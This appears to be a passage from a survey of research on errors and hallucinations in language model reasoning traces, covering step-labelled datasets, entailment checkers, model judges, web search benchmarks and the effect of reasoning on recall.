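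Jacovi and colleagues moved an answer to a separate dataset if it had any step on which fewer than three of the five annotators agreed. This removed 18% of the answers, so REVEAL's error rates cover only the clearer cases. In the removed answers, annotators most often disagreed on factual steps about how much general knowledge they could use to fill a gap in the evidence. On logical steps, they most often disagreed about calculations and units.

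Finer labels create more disagreement. *Fine-Tuning Small Reasoning Models for Quantum Field Theory* (2026) reports that when a model classified errors in physics solutions, experts often considered a different label equally valid. The researchers therefore kept the number of labels to a minimum.

### Newer datasets

GRACE is the closest successor to REVEAL. Pham and colleagues gave ten models the source documents and prompted them to reason step by step with citations. People labelled 437 of the traces and found faults in 44% and 49% of the steps on two sets of questions about Wikipedia passages, and in 29% and 31% on two sets of logic questions from standardized exams. Half of the traces with a faulty step still ended in the correct answer.

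GRACE's result seems to match REVEAL's but can't confirm it. Pham and colleagues chose traces on which three automatic judges disagreed, so the error rates don't represent ordinary traces. The two kinds of error also come from different questions, whereas REVEAL's facts and inferences come from the same traces. By an automatic count, at least 97% of the errors on GRACE's Wikipedia questions involved mishandled evidence, and at least 98% of those on its exam questions involved faulty reasoning. The exam questions may simply have been easier for these models.

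Other recent datasets cover longer traces but don't make REVEAL's comparison either:

- *Streaming Hallucination Detection in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) has labels for more than 200,000 steps. Between 14% and 39% of the steps were faulty, depending on the model. Claude 4.5 assigned the labels, guided by whether the final answer was correct, so the labels are not an independent test of how often good answers follow bad steps.
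- *Can Large Language Models Detect Errors in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning?* (2025) had people label whole sections of a trace, each covering a subtask such as checking a calculation. A section can contain several facts and inferences.
- *LSR-Ben* (2026) records only the first faulty step. Its "factual errors" are contradictions of the question, such as moving John to London when the question has him living in New York. A false claim about the world would normally fall under another heading, "knowledge-based errors".
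- *ReasoningLens* (2026) had GPT-5.4 insert errors into traces that seemed free of them, because some types of error are rare in natural traces. The exact position of each error is therefore known, but the dataset can't show which errors models make by themselves.

It therefore isn't clear whether current reasoning models still make more mistakes about facts than about logic. The answer probably depends on the questions the models are asked. In the maths traces that Hu and colleagues studied, most of the errors they called factual were actually calculation mistakes.

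Labelling each step also fails to detect missing steps, because every sentence in a passage can be true even when a necessary step is absent. *When the Chain Breaks* (2026) describes a user examining a trace in which the model gathered the facts it needed and then abandoned that line of thought without comparing them.

### Entailment checkers

People can't label every trace by hand, so researchers use software such as entailment checkers, which are models trained to decide whether one text follows from another. A checker receives a source and a claim and returns a score between 0 and 1. Given the council notice about the Kell Bridge, it should give a high score to "the weight limit is 18 tonnes" and a low one to "heavier vehicles face a £1,000 fine". These models can be small. HHEM-2.1-Open, which Vectara uses for its leaderboard, has 110 million weights.

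Jacovi and colleagues tested an entailment checker and several prompted language models on REVEAL. They scored them by F1, which combines two measures. Precision is the share of flagged steps that are really faulty, and recall is the share of faulty steps that the checker flags:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

If a trace has 16 faulty steps and a checker flags 10 steps, 8 of them correctly, the checker's precision is 0.8, its recall is 0.5 and its F1 is about 0.62. Jacovi and colleagues calculated F1 separately for the faulty steps and the good ones, then averaged the two scores.

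The entailment checker was the best at deciding whether a paragraph supported a fact, with 88.4%, but scored only 47.3% on whether an inference was valid. A program that called every inference valid would have scored about 44%. PaLM 2, then a leading language model, scored 85.9% on facts and 77.6% on logic. The prompted models were too ready to accept an inference as valid. (Facts were easier only as a yes-or-no question. When the checker also had to distinguish a contradiction from missing evidence, PaLM 2's score fell to 70.7%.)

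The models that wrote the traces did worse on facts, while the checkers did worse on logic. Both groups of models are old, but GRACE tests newer ones as judges. The table averages the published F1 scores over the two Wikipedia sets and the two exam sets. The last row gives the calculated baseline score of a judge that flags every step, assuming F1 refers to the faulty steps.

| Judge | Steps based on Wikipedia passages | Steps in exam logic |
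|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 79.3% | 83.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 81.5% | 75.6% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 77.3% | 77.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 54.2% | 37.3% |
| Flags every step | 63.4% | 46.3% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro was better at judging logic than facts, whereas GPT-5.4 and the small models were better at judging facts, though Llama would have scored higher by flagging every step. However, it's easier to get a high F1 when more of the steps are faulty, and the Wikipedia traces had more faulty steps. This alone makes the baseline differ by 17 points between the two columns, which is as large as Llama's gap and much larger than GPT-5.4's. The best judges of 2026 therefore don't clearly share the old weakness in judging logic.

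### Model judges and FaithJudge

A model judge is a general language model with instructions for grading. It can apply more complicated rules than an entailment checker and can explain its verdict. *SAFE* (2026), for example, instructs the judge to check factual steps for contradictions, missing support and false claims that information is absent, but logical steps only for invalid inferences. Clear definitions help the judge detect errors, as Gemma 4's F1 fell from 77.5% to 68.8% when Pham and colleagues removed the list of error types from the instructions.

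*Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (Tamber, Bao and colleagues, 2025) compared checkers and judges on FaithBench, the collection of hard summaries that people had labelled. It measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of faulty summaries caught and the share of good ones passed, so guessing scores 50%. The best existing method, OpenAI's o3-mini with a standard prompt, scored only 68.8%. HHEM scored 52.6% on whole summaries and 66.7% when another model first split them into separate claims.

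Tamber and colleagues then built FaithJudge, which grades each of an article's ten summaries by showing the judge the other nine, with the annotators' notes on which phrases were wrong and why. With o3-mini as the judge, balanced accuracy rose to 84%. FaithJudge flagged 322 of the 396 summaries with unwanted errors and passed 176 of the 203 good ones.

The human notes probably help because models often make similar mistakes on the same article, so a note on one summary points to the tricky passage. Because FaithJudge needs people to label several answers based on each document, it suits a fixed benchmark but not a chatbot answering questions about new documents.

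FaithJudge also ranked models more like human annotators did than Vectara's older leaderboard, which uses HHEM. Among the 45 possible pairs of ten models, the older leaderboard's order disagreed with the annotators' on 16, and FaithJudge's disagreed on six. This comparison is somewhat unfair to HHEM, because it was one of the detectors that the researchers had used to pick FaithBench's hard articles. On an ordinary set of answers to questions, FaithJudge improved balanced accuracy from 81.6% to 85.4%, a much smaller gain than on FaithBench.

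FaithJudge still undercounts errors, especially for models that make many. It flagged 40% of the summaries with benign additions and 57% of those with questionable additions, so its error rates don't exactly match either a strict or a lenient definition of error. Tamber and colleagues excluded both groups when they calculated the 84%.

A judge without a source must rely on its own memory. Qiu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents*, inserted errors into factual passages and asked 14 models to find them. On English passages, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 85% for deciding whether a passage contained an error, with half a point given for answering "uncertain". GPT-5.4 scored 71%, and most of the others scored between 50% and 70%. Identifying which words were wrong was harder, with F1 scores of 73% for Gemini and 43% for GPT-5.4. Turning on reasoning improved detection in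 five Qwen3 models, and giving them search results generally improved it more. Reasoning also made these models less likely to answer "uncertain" about invented people and things.

A judge model may have learned the same falsehoods as the model it is judging. Yu and colleagues point out that the two models' agreement may then be a shared mistake rather than evidence that the answer is correct, particularly if they belong to the same family.

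### Rare errors and long traces

Even a good judge raises many false alarms when errors are rare. Suppose 20 of 1,000 steps are faulty, and a judge catches 80% of them but also wrongly flags 10% of the good steps. It will flag 16 faulty steps and 98 good ones, so about six out of seven alarms will be false.

*EngTrace* (2025) found a milder version of this problem in solutions to engineering problems. Within correct answers, a model judge flagged 15 steps, but an expert confirmed only seven as errors. A program that recalculated the arithmetic was more precise, with real slips in 171 of the 189 steps it flagged. Together, the judge and the program found only 36% of the faulty steps in correct answers.

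Software can check every step exactly if the problem is formal enough. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) uses computer-generated maths problems and very small models, about the size of GPT-2. A model trained only on valid traces still wrote invalid ones for 31.6% of its correct answers on the hardest problems. The researchers trained another model on traces swapped between unrelated problems. It never wrote a valid trace, but it correctly answered 82% of problems like those in its training, so a developer who checked only the answers would have rated it fairly highly.

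Long traces are also harder to check. In the physics study, the researchers first gave a strong model the entire trace and the correct solution. This failed on traces of more than 10,000 tokens because the model couldn't separate the important steps from the rest. Judging each line separately didn't work either, because line breaks often didn't match the breaks in the reasoning. Short prompted traces like REVEAL's, which average 3.4 steps, avoid both problems, so a checker's score on them may be a poor guide to its performance on a reasoning model's trace.

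### How reasoning can hide signs of error

Some detectors look for signs of uncertainty in the model instead of using a source or a judge. They may measure the probability the model gave its words, prompt it to state its certainty, or compare its answers when the same question is repeated. Cheng, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Obscures Hallucination Cues in Large Language Models*, tested whether such methods still work after the model has written out its reasoning.

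Researchers found that reasoning makes a model more confident in its answer, even when the answer is wrong. Asked for Walter Matthau's first film, one model gave a wrong answer after a trace that appealed to "reliable sources such as IMDb and Wikipedia". The model's stated certainty was 0.2 without the trace and 1.0 with it. Repeating the question worked slightly better in this case, since the correct film, *The Kentuckian*, came up in three of 15 attempts with one method and one of 20 with another.

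On multiple-choice science questions, reasoning raised the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B from 90.5% to 97.7% but made its errors harder to detect from its confidence. The chance that the model was less confident in a randomly chosen wrong answer than in a randomly chosen right one fell from 86% to 77%. This measure is called AUROC, and guessing gives 50%.

Cheng and colleagues then ran 768 comparisons, covering eight detectors, four open models, four sets of questions or articles, three ways of prompting for reasoning and two ways of grading. Reasoning lowered the detector's AUROC in 440 of them, or 57%. If reasoning had no effect, the AUROC would fall in about half by chance, so the overall effect is modest, but it varied by detector. One that asks the model to evaluate its own output got worse in 68 of 96 comparisons, one based on word probabilities in 64, and EigenScore, which compares repeated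 answers, in 48, or half.

Part of the decline may have a different cause. Reasoning corrected about three quarters of Llama's errors on the science questions, probably the ones it had been least sure about, so the remaining errors would be harder to detect even if reasoning had not obscured them. A better test would use only questions that the model gets wrong both with and without reasoning. The models were also small or old, and Cheng and colleagues couldn't run the detectors on commercial ones because several methods need access to a model's internal activity.

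Whichever explanation is right, reasoning leaves users with fewer wrong answers, but the model's confidence is a poorer guide to which answers are wrong. Asking the same question several times and comparing the answers is more reliable, though it fails when the model makes the same mistake every time.

### When the trace is summarised or hidden

Most of these methods require the full trace, which providers often don't reveal. In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026), researchers tested OpenAI models on 22 cases from the European Court of Human Rights. OpenAI hid the models' reasoning, and the summaries it offered instead were often empty. The researchers assessed only the final output, since even a full summary might not reflect the reasoning accurately.

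Yu and colleagues return to the trace with the wrong remainders to show what each level of access allows. The problem is to find the remainder when 1024 × 1047 × 1050 × 1053 is divided by 33. The model's answer was 27, and the correct answer is 3.

| What the user sees | What the user can check |
|---|---|
| Full trace | That 27 is wrong, that the first error is the remainder of 1024, that later steps reuse it, and that the answer matches the trace |
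| Summary mentioning modular arithmetic and a result of 27 | That 27 is wrong, and that the answer matches the summary |
| Answer only | That 27 is wrong |

In all three cases, the user can detect the wrong answer by doing the calculation independently. Anyone can also check a factual claim against a reliable source, or a citation against the cited page, without seeing the trace. Someone with a record of the model's searches and other actions can check those too. Hiding the trace mainly prevents users from finding out where an error began, and so whether to correct a fact or an inference.

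A user who reads a summary of a reasoning trace can check only what the summary includes. If it gives a wrong date, the user can't tell whether the model used that date or the summary introduced it. Even if every statement in the summary is true, the omitted steps may contain errors.

Influences on an answer are harder to detect than wrong facts because final answers often omit them. In Young's hint experiments, a user who saw only final answers that didn't mention the hint would have had to ask the questions again without it to notice its effect. The number of reasoning tokens billed wouldn't show whether the trace acknowledged the hint either, since Young found no consistent relationship between acknowledgment and trace length.

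A provider can run its own checks on traces that it keeps from users, but outsiders can't repeat them.

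## What access to sources changes

To find out which errors a source removes and which it adds, researchers can compare one model's wrong answers with and without it.

### One model with and without Wikipedia

Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2022) ran an early experiment of this kind in *ReAct*, using PaLM-540B, a large Google model of the time. They tested it on HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from two or more Wikipedia passages, and on Fever, in which the model decides whether Wikipedia supports a claim, refutes it or contains too little information to tell.

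The model answered either from memory or with a simple Wikipedia tool that had three commands. *Search* fetched the first five sentences of the page with a given name, *lookup* found the next sentence on that page containing a given phrase, and *finish* submitted the answer. The researchers tested both versions with and without written reasoning, which covered all four combinations. ReAct is the version with both reasoning and the tool.

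| | HotpotQA | Fever |
|---|---|---|
| From memory, answer at once | 28.7% | 57.1% |
| From memory, reasoning trace | 29.4% | 56.3% |
| Wikipedia tool, no reasoning trace | 25.7% | 58.9% |
| Wikipedia tool and reasoning trace (ReAct) | 27.4% | 60.9% |

When the model wrote out its reasoning, the tool raised accuracy on Fever by 4.6 points and lowered it on HotpotQA by 2 points. Yao and colleagues point out that true and false claims in Fever may differ only in a small detail, so looking up that detail is especially useful there.

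On HotpotQA, the tool changed the kinds of errors but hardly changed their number. The researchers sampled 50 correct and 50 wrong answers from each of the two versions with reasoning and labelled the 200 traces by hand. "Hallucination" here means that the trace contained invented facts or reasoning. The first two columns of figures give the published results as shares of the correct or the wrong answers. The last two give shares of all questions, calculated from those results and the accuracy scores.

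| | Memory, share of group | ReAct, share of group | Memory, share of all questions | ReAct, share of all questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Correct answers** | | | **29.4%** | **27.4%** |
| Sound reasoning and facts | 86% | 94% | 25.3% | 25.8% |
| Hallucination | 14% | 6% | 4.1% | 1.6% |
| **Wrong answers** | | | **70.6%** | **72.6%** |
| Hallucination | 56% | 0% | 39.5% | 0% |
| Reasoning error | 16% | 47% | 11.3% | 34.1% |
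| Search found nothing useful | – | 23% | – | 16.7% |
| Right answer, different wording from the answer key | 28% | 29% | 19.8% | 21.1% |

With the tool, wrong answers due to hallucination fell from about 40% of all questions to none in the sample. But reasoning errors rose by about 23 percentage points and failed searches added about 17, so accuracy hardly changed.

Yao and colleagues attribute the rise in reasoning errors to the format. The model had to alternate between a thought, a command and the tool's reply, which left it less freedom to plan. It often got stuck in a loop, repeating the same thought and command, and the researchers counted these loops as reasoning errors. Because no step in a loop draws a false conclusion, the 34% overstates how often the model reasoned badly about what it had read. Yao and colleagues don't report loops separately.

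Some of the reasoning errors may also have occurred when the model worked from memory but gone uncounted, because each wrong answer got only one label. Suppose a model working from memory invents a date and then misuses it. If the annotator labels that trace a hallucination, the misuse isn't recorded. If Wikipedia supplies the right date and the model misuses it in the same way, the annotator labels the trace a reasoning error.

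The samples are small. ReAct's wrong answers included no hallucinations, but there were only about 50 of them, so the true rate could still be as high as about 6%. Even so, the changes in hallucinations and in reasoning errors are much too large to be due to chance.

The failed searches reflect the limits of the tool more than those of searching in general. The tool could fetch a page only by its name and showed only the first five sentences. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that it was far weaker than the search systems of the day, but they wanted the model to find information by reasoning, as a person would. The model is also four years old and had learned the format from six examples in the prompt. When the researchers trained smaller versions of PaLM on 3,000 successful ReAct traces, ReAct went from the worst of the four methods to the best, so unfamiliarity with the format caused much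 of the trouble. The size of the exchange depends on this tool and model, so the lasting result is the kind of exchange that took place.

Software can detect the tool's failures more easily than invented facts. An invented date looks like any other date, but a program can check whether the model has used up its steps without giving an answer. On HotpotQA, Yao and colleagues had the system fall back on memory if it hadn't answered within seven steps, taking the most common answer from 21 attempts. That raised accuracy to 35.1%, compared with 27.4% for ReAct alone and 33.4% for the 21 attempts alone. On Fever, the opposite order worked best. The system began with 21 attempts from memory, turned to Wikipedia if no answer appeared in at least half of them, and scored 64.6%.

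### Searching between steps

An ordinary RAG system searches once, using the user's question, and then answers. This fails when the question doesn't contain the words needed to find the answer. If someone asks where the designer of the Kell Bridge was born, the search brings up a page about the bridge, which names Ada Brandt as the designer but doesn't give her birthplace. The search misses Brandt's page because it doesn't mention the bridge. The system has to read the first page, find Brandt's name and search for that.

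Doing this is called interleaved retrieval, and ReAct is a simple form of it. At step t, the model's input is everything that has happened so far:

c(t) = (o₁, a₁, o₂, a₂, …, o(t))

Each o is something the model has received, such as the question or a tool's reply, and each a is something it has done. Without reasoning, the model can only choose a command. ReAct also lets it write a thought, which brings no reply from the tool but becomes part of c(t + 1) and so affects the next command. In the example, the thought might be "The designer was Ada Brandt, so I need her birthplace."

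When a model uses what it read on one page to choose its next search, an error can spread. If it misreads the first page and writes down the builder's name instead of the designer's, the second search will find an accurate page about the wrong person. Every fact in the answer will then have a source, and checking each claim against its page will reveal an error only in the step that linked the two pages.

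*ToolQA* (Zhuang, Yu and colleagues, 2023) tested tool use on questions that models can't answer from memory. Most are about data the models had very probably never seen, such as recent flight records or an invented person's diary. One question is whether a flight from Los Angeles to Chicago on a particular day was cancelled or diverted. The easy questions require one piece of information, while the hard ones require the model to compare or average several. Models had 13 tools, including database filters, a calculator and a program that runs code.

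| | 800 easy questions | 730 hard questions |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, answer at once | 5.6% | 2.0% |
| ChatGPT, reasoning trace | 5.1% | 1.4% |
| Chameleon, which plans its tool use in advance | 10.6% | 1.9% |
| ReAct with GPT-3 | 43.1% | 5.1% |
| ReAct with GPT-3.5 | 36.8% | 8.2% |

Reasoning without tools didn't help, as expected when the model has nothing to recall. Chameleon had the same tools as ReAct but couldn't adjust its plan to their results, and Zhuang and colleagues attribute its many unworkable plans to this. The gap on easy questions suggests that much of ReAct's advantage comes from reading one result before choosing the next step, although the two systems also differ in other ways.

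When Zhuang and colleagues classified the failures of ReAct with GPT-3.5, they found mostly errors in using the tools. On easy questions, 45% of failures involved calling a tool with the wrong inputs, as did 48% on hard ones. The model also searched the wrong source, for instance looking in a diary for information about flights, probably because both contain dates.

Sometimes the model invented the tool's reply. The reply is text in the model's input, and the model can write such text itself. On one hard question about coffee prices, GPT-3.5 made up results that the tool had never returned and based its next steps on them. Access to a source therefore doesn't rule out premise errors. These errors can also be harder to spot than a guess from memory, because the invented figure looks like something the model found.

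GPT-3.5 is old, and current models use tools far better. Developers have also started to train models to search, instead of only showing them examples.

### Web search on hard questions

Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026), in *HALLUHARD*, tested much newer models with real web search. Their benchmark has 950 opening questions, with 250 each on legal cases, research papers and medical guidelines, and 200 on programming. Another language model, acting as the user, writes a follow-up question after each of the first two answers, so every conversation has three answers. The instructions require the tested model to cite a source for each factual claim.

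A judge built on GPT-5-mini then checks the claims. It searches the web for the cited source, downloads up to two web pages and one PDF per search step, picks out the most relevant passages and decides two things:

- whether the source exists and matches the details in the citation (a *reference failure* if not)
- whether the source fully supports the claim (a *content-grounding failure* if not)

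A claim counts as hallucinated if the cited source doesn't exist or doesn't support the claim. In one example, a model cited a real paper on SimpleQA but said the benchmark covers time-sensitive knowledge, when the paper requires answers that don't change over time. A judge that checked only whether the paper exists would have passed this claim.

Programming answers rarely cite anything, so the judge checks them for invented packages, imports and functions, and flags the whole answer if it finds one. To save money, Fan and colleagues used 100 opening questions in each of the other three areas and sampled five claims per answer, for at most 1,500 claims per model in each area.

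They ran two of the models both with and without search:

| | GPT-5.2 thinking, no search | GPT-5.2 thinking, search | Claude Opus 4.5, no search | Claude Opus 4.5, search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal cases | 33.5% | 35.6% | 44.8% | 33.0% |
| Research papers | 75.3% | 52.6% | 84.0% | 29.6% |
| Medical guidelines | 74.0% | 48.8% | 85.6% | 29.2% |
| Programming | 32.2% | 15.8% | 25.7% | 29.0% |
| Average | 53.8% | 38.2% | 60.0% | 30.2% |

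Search halved Opus 4.5's average rate and cut GPT-5.2's by more than a quarter. Nearly all of Opus 4.5's improvement came from research papers and medical guidelines, where both models had done very poorly from memory. The two small increases, for GPT-5.2 on law and Opus 4.5 on programming, could easily be due to chance.

For research papers, Fan and colleagues also report the two kinds of failure separately. With search, reference failures fell from 28.1% to 6.4% of claims for GPT-5.2 and from 38.6% to 7.0% for Opus 4.5. Content-grounding failures fell from 73.8% to 51.6% and from 83.9% to 29.5%. These categories overlap, because a source that doesn't exist can't support anything. Subtracting the reference failures from the overall rate leaves the claims that cite a real source which doesn't support them:

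| Research papers | GPT-5.2 thinking, no search | GPT-5.2 thinking, search | Claude Opus 4.5, no search | Claude Opus 4.5, search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference missing or wrong | 28.1% | 6.4% | 38.6% | 7.0% |
| Real reference, claim not supported | 47.2% | 46.2% | 45.4% | 22.6% |
| Real reference, claim supported | 24.7% | 47.4% | 16.0% | 70.4% |

For GPT-5.2, search removed most of the bad references but barely changed the share of claims whose source was real but didn't support them. For Opus 4.5, it halved that share as well. Search therefore reliably fixes the citation itself, but its effect on whether the cited text supports the claim varies a lot between models. Wu and colleagues found a similar difference between citation validity and support in GPT-4o's medical answers with search.

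Fan and colleagues offer two reasons for the difference. First, many papers are available mainly as PDFs, which the models couldn't open from the search results, so a model might cite a paper after seeing only its title and a snippet. Second, GPT-5.2 cited more research papers, while Claude cited more encyclopedic pages, which a model can read in full. If this explanation is right, part of Claude's advantage comes from choosing easier sources, which may not be the ones a researcher wants.

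### Why the rates are so high

The rate of about 30% for the best model with search can include true claims, so it isn't the share of claims that are false. The judge's instructions for legal claims allow no partial credit. If a claim has three parts and the source supports only two, the claim fails, and a citation with the right case but the wrong page number fails too. A true statement attached to the wrong source also counts as hallucinated.

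The requirement to cite also makes the rates without search worse than they would be for ordinary answers from memory. A model may be able to state what a guideline recommends without being able to reproduce its title and date. Some of the benefit of search in this test therefore comes from not having to produce references from memory.

The judge also makes mistakes. Two postgraduate students checked more than 120 claims from ten answers about research papers. The judge agreed with their joint verdict on 97% of the references but only 87.9% of the content. It reads at most about 1,500 words of evidence per claim, so it may miss support in a long paper. Fan and colleagues don't report whether it is more often too strict or too lenient. An error rate of 12% matters when the result is 30%, but it matters less for the comparison with and without search, because the same judge graded both.

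OpenAI's own figures for GPT-5, which it released in August 2025, are far lower. On FActScore, which checks the individual claims in biographies, gpt-5-thinking has a rate of 3.7% in OpenAI's chart *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Disabled)* and 1.0% in its chart *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Enabled)*. Weaker models had more room to improve. The highest rate is 37.7% in the first chart and 5.7% in the second, though the first covers two more models.

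The gap between 1% and 30% mostly reflects differences between the tests. OpenAI counts false statements, while Fan and colleagues also count unsupported ones, and the topics differ. Fan and colleagues built their benchmark partly because older tests had become too easy. On LongFact, which asks for long answers about well-documented topics, the GPT-5 models had an error rate of around 1% even without browsing. On SimpleQA, gpt-5-thinking with web search scored 95.1%, close to the practical maximum, since about 3% of the test's own answers are wrong. Search therefore prevents most errors on short questions whose answers are on easily found pages, but a much smaller share when the answer has to describe what a little-read paper says.

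Both models in the search comparison are about a year old, and newer ones may well do better.

### Errors that carry over to later answers

In a conversation, the model's earlier answers are part of its input, so it can repeat a reference it invented earlier. Fan and colleagues counted how many of the incorrect references in a first answer about research papers came up again later. GPT-5.2 repeated 34 of 166 (20%) without thinking and 12.5% with thinking. Opus 4.5 repeated 10 of 256 (4%).

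In law, research and medicine, hallucination rates rose over the three answers. Fan and colleagues argue that this is because models build on their own mistakes. Repetition alone can't account for much of the rise, since even GPT-5.2 without thinking, which repeated the largest share of its bad references, reused only about 20% of them. The follow-up questions may simply be harder, because a user who has read a general answer tends to ask for specifics, and the second language model was instructed to do so in legal conversations. In programming, the rates fell, which Fan and colleagues attribute to the tasks narrowing from building a whole program to fixing one function.

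The count of repeated references covers only models without search. Searching again could correct an earlier mistake, but a model may skip that search when the reference is already in its input.

### What thinking added

Fan and colleagues also varied how much the models reasoned before answering, again without search. The results for legal cases are:

| Reasoning effort | GPT-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.5 |
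|---|---|---|
| None | 46.4% | – |
| Low | 28.8% | 46.2% |
| Medium | 33.5% | 44.7% |
| High | 25.7% | 44.8% |

Turning reasoning on helped GPT-5.2 a lot on these questions, but raising the effort further didn't consistently help, and the effort level made no difference for Opus 4.5. Fan and colleagues suggest that models write longer, more detailed answers when they reason more, which creates more chances for error. GPT-5.2 cited 647 different references without reasoning and 920 at high effort, but the number of hallucinated claims in the sample still fell from about 590 to 380.

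The benefit was smaller elsewhere. Averaged over all four areas, reasoning lowered GPT-5.2's rate from 58.8% to 53.8%, and adding search lowered it to 38.2%. On medical guidelines, reasoning didn't help, with rates of 72.7% without it and 74% with it. DeepSeek's model did about equally badly in both modes, at 75.8% and 76.8%. Every run with search also used reasoning, so the benchmark doesn't measure how much search would help a model that answers without reasoning.

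### When the retrieved text isn't enough

A search can return a page on the right topic that doesn't contain the answer. Suppose the truck driver asks what the weight limit on the Kell Bridge was in 2015, and the search returns only the 2021 notice. Nobody could work out the 2015 limit from that notice. A careful model would decline to answer, but a careless one might say 18 tonnes. It might be more likely to do this than if it had no document, because the notice contains a number that looks like an answer.

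Accuracy alone can't reveal this. In the invented results below, a model answers 100 questions without documents and then with documents that don't contain the answers:

| | Correct | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| No documents | 30 | 20 | 50 |
| Documents without the answer | 34 | 46 | 20 |

Retrieval raises accuracy by four points, perhaps because the documents help the model recall what it learned in training, but it also more than doubles the number of wrong answers. A developer who looks only at accuracy would miss the increase in errors.

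*Sufficient Context* (2024) describes a way to measure this effect. A language model first judges whether the retrieved documents are sufficient to infer the answer. A separate prompt is then used to label each response as correct, abstaining or hallucinated (meaning any incorrect answer). Together, the two labels distinguish errors made by misreading adequate evidence from errors made by answering without it. To reduce errors of the first kind, a model needs to read the documents better, while the second kind calls for better retrieval or a model that abstains more often.

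Retrieval doesn't always make a system more likely to answer. In the legal audit by Magesh and colleagues, most of Ask Practical Law AI's responses were refusals or otherwise incomplete. In ReAct, by contrast, a useless search result often disrupted the model's reasoning, and it had trouble finding another approach.

A misleading document is harder to handle than an insufficient one. *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (2026) gives small models the same questions with four kinds of context, each made up of five passages. The passages support the answer, support it less well, lack it, or include one that the researchers edited to give a plausible wrong answer. The model should answer in the first two cases and decline in the other two. Under the basic prompt, weaker support only slightly reduced the share of answered questions that the model got exactly right, from 56.9%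 to 54.9%. As the title states, instructing models to decline did not work when the context was misleading.

That failure isn't surprising. A model can determine from the text that the 2021 notice doesn't cover 2015. But if somebody has changed "18 tonnes" to "13 tonnes", the notice contains no sign of the change, so an instruction to decline when the evidence is poor doesn't help. Detecting the change requires knowledge from elsewhere. Two of the five methods in the study therefore have the model answer again without the passages, so that the system can compare the two answers.

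Memory and source also disagree when the memory is out of date. A system that declined to answer whenever they differed would not give the truck driver the 18-tonne limit, because the model's answer from memory is 26 tonnes. Comparing the two also wouldn't help with facts the model never learned, because its answer from memory would be a guess.

A model that can choose when to search faces a similar difficulty, since it has to recognise when it doesn't know something. Fan and colleagues asked models without search 350 short questions, some about obscure artworks and papers and others about invented ones. The models often declined to answer questions about the invented ones but tended to guess about the obscure ones. The researchers suspect that models retain a faint trace of obscure things from training, enough to prompt a guess. *PhantomBench* found little difference between rare and invented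 concepts, so the pattern may depend on the questions. If Fan and colleagues are right, though, models are most likely to skip a search when asked about obscure facts, which are the ones they most need to look up.

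## What switching on reasoning changes in answers from memory

A model without a source gains no new information by writing out its reasoning, but it often answers differently. The trace can help it recall a fact it would otherwise have missed. It can also lead the model away from a correct answer, or to a guess when it would otherwise have declined to answer.

The experiments below keep the model the same and vary only the reasoning. In Qwen3, for example, the software switches reasoning off by putting an empty reasoning section into the input, so the model answers directly. Users of Gemini 2.5 Flash can set the number of reasoning tokens to zero. GPT-5 has only a "minimal" setting, at which it writes few or no reasoning tokens.

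Turning reasoning off doesn't always stop a model from writing it out. In *Thinking Inertia* (2026), most of the six models usually gave only an answer to yes-or-no questions when thinking was off, but they wrote out some reasoning more often as the range of possible answers widened. Experiments with open questions may therefore understate how much a reasoning trace changes answers.

### Correct answers in repeated attempts

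In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues asked three models (Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-32B) 2,000 closed-book questions, each 100 times with reasoning and 100 times without. Half came from SimpleQA-Verified, a corrected version of SimpleQA, and half from EntityQuestions, which fills in templates such as "Who is the author of [X]?"

Their main measure is pass@k, the probability that at least one of k answers to a question is correct. If c of n sampled answers are correct, the estimate is

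pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to pick k answers out of n. The fraction is the chance of picking only wrong answers. If 5 of 100 answers are correct, pass@1 is 5%, pass@10 is about 42% and pass@100 is 100%. Averaged over all questions, pass@1 is ordinary accuracy, while a high k shows whether the model can produce the correct answer at all.

Reasoning raised pass@k for all three models on both sets of questions, and the gap often widened as k grew. For Qwen3-32B on SimpleQA-Verified, pass@k nearly doubled. If reasoning only made likely answers more likely, the gap should have narrowed, since 100 attempts would turn up those answers with or without reasoning. Gekhman and colleagues conclude that reasoning gives a model access to facts it otherwise practically couldn't reach. This fits the WikiProfile results, in which models used a trace to recover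 many facts they had stored but couldn't recall directly.

Pass@k doesn't penalize wrong answers, so a model that is right once and wrong 99 times gets a full score at k = 100. More varied guesses would also raise the score, because a hundred different guesses at a year will usually include the right one. The researchers partly guarded against this on EntityQuestions by using only question types with too many possible answers for easy guessing, such as those about authors and spouses. Reasoning helped there too.

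Reasoning doesn't seem to help by breaking hard questions into parts. About 90% of the SimpleQA-Verified questions require only one fact, and the researchers found no sign that reasoning helped more on those labelled as needing several steps, though there were few of these.

### Filler text and recalled facts

A model performs a fixed amount of computation for each token, so any text before the answer adds computation, regardless of its content. To test whether this alone could explain the benefit of reasoning, Gekhman and colleagues replaced each of Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning traces with "Let me think.", repeated to the length of the original. The model then answered from the question and the filler.

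| | SimpleQA-Verified | EntityQuestions |
|---|---|---|
| No reasoning | 20.6% | 45.7% |
| Meaningless filler | 26.2% | 55.4% |
| Real trace | 27.9% | 56.9% |

The figures for the real trace leave out 25 of the 1,000 questions in one set and 39 of the 1,000 in the other, so the comparison with the other rows is approximate. Even so, filler produced most of the improvement on a single attempt, though it did worse than the real trace over many attempts.

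To check whether the model simply performs better in reasoning mode because of how Google trained it, the researchers also tried a single "Let me think." in that mode. The long filler consistently produced better results. For example, when asked what year the National Inventors Hall of Fame inducted Mary Engle Pennington, the model answered 2019 without reasoning and 2018, the correct year, with reasoning, although its trace only restated the question and planned a web search that the model couldn't run. The long filler also led to 2018, but the single phrase led to a wrong answer.

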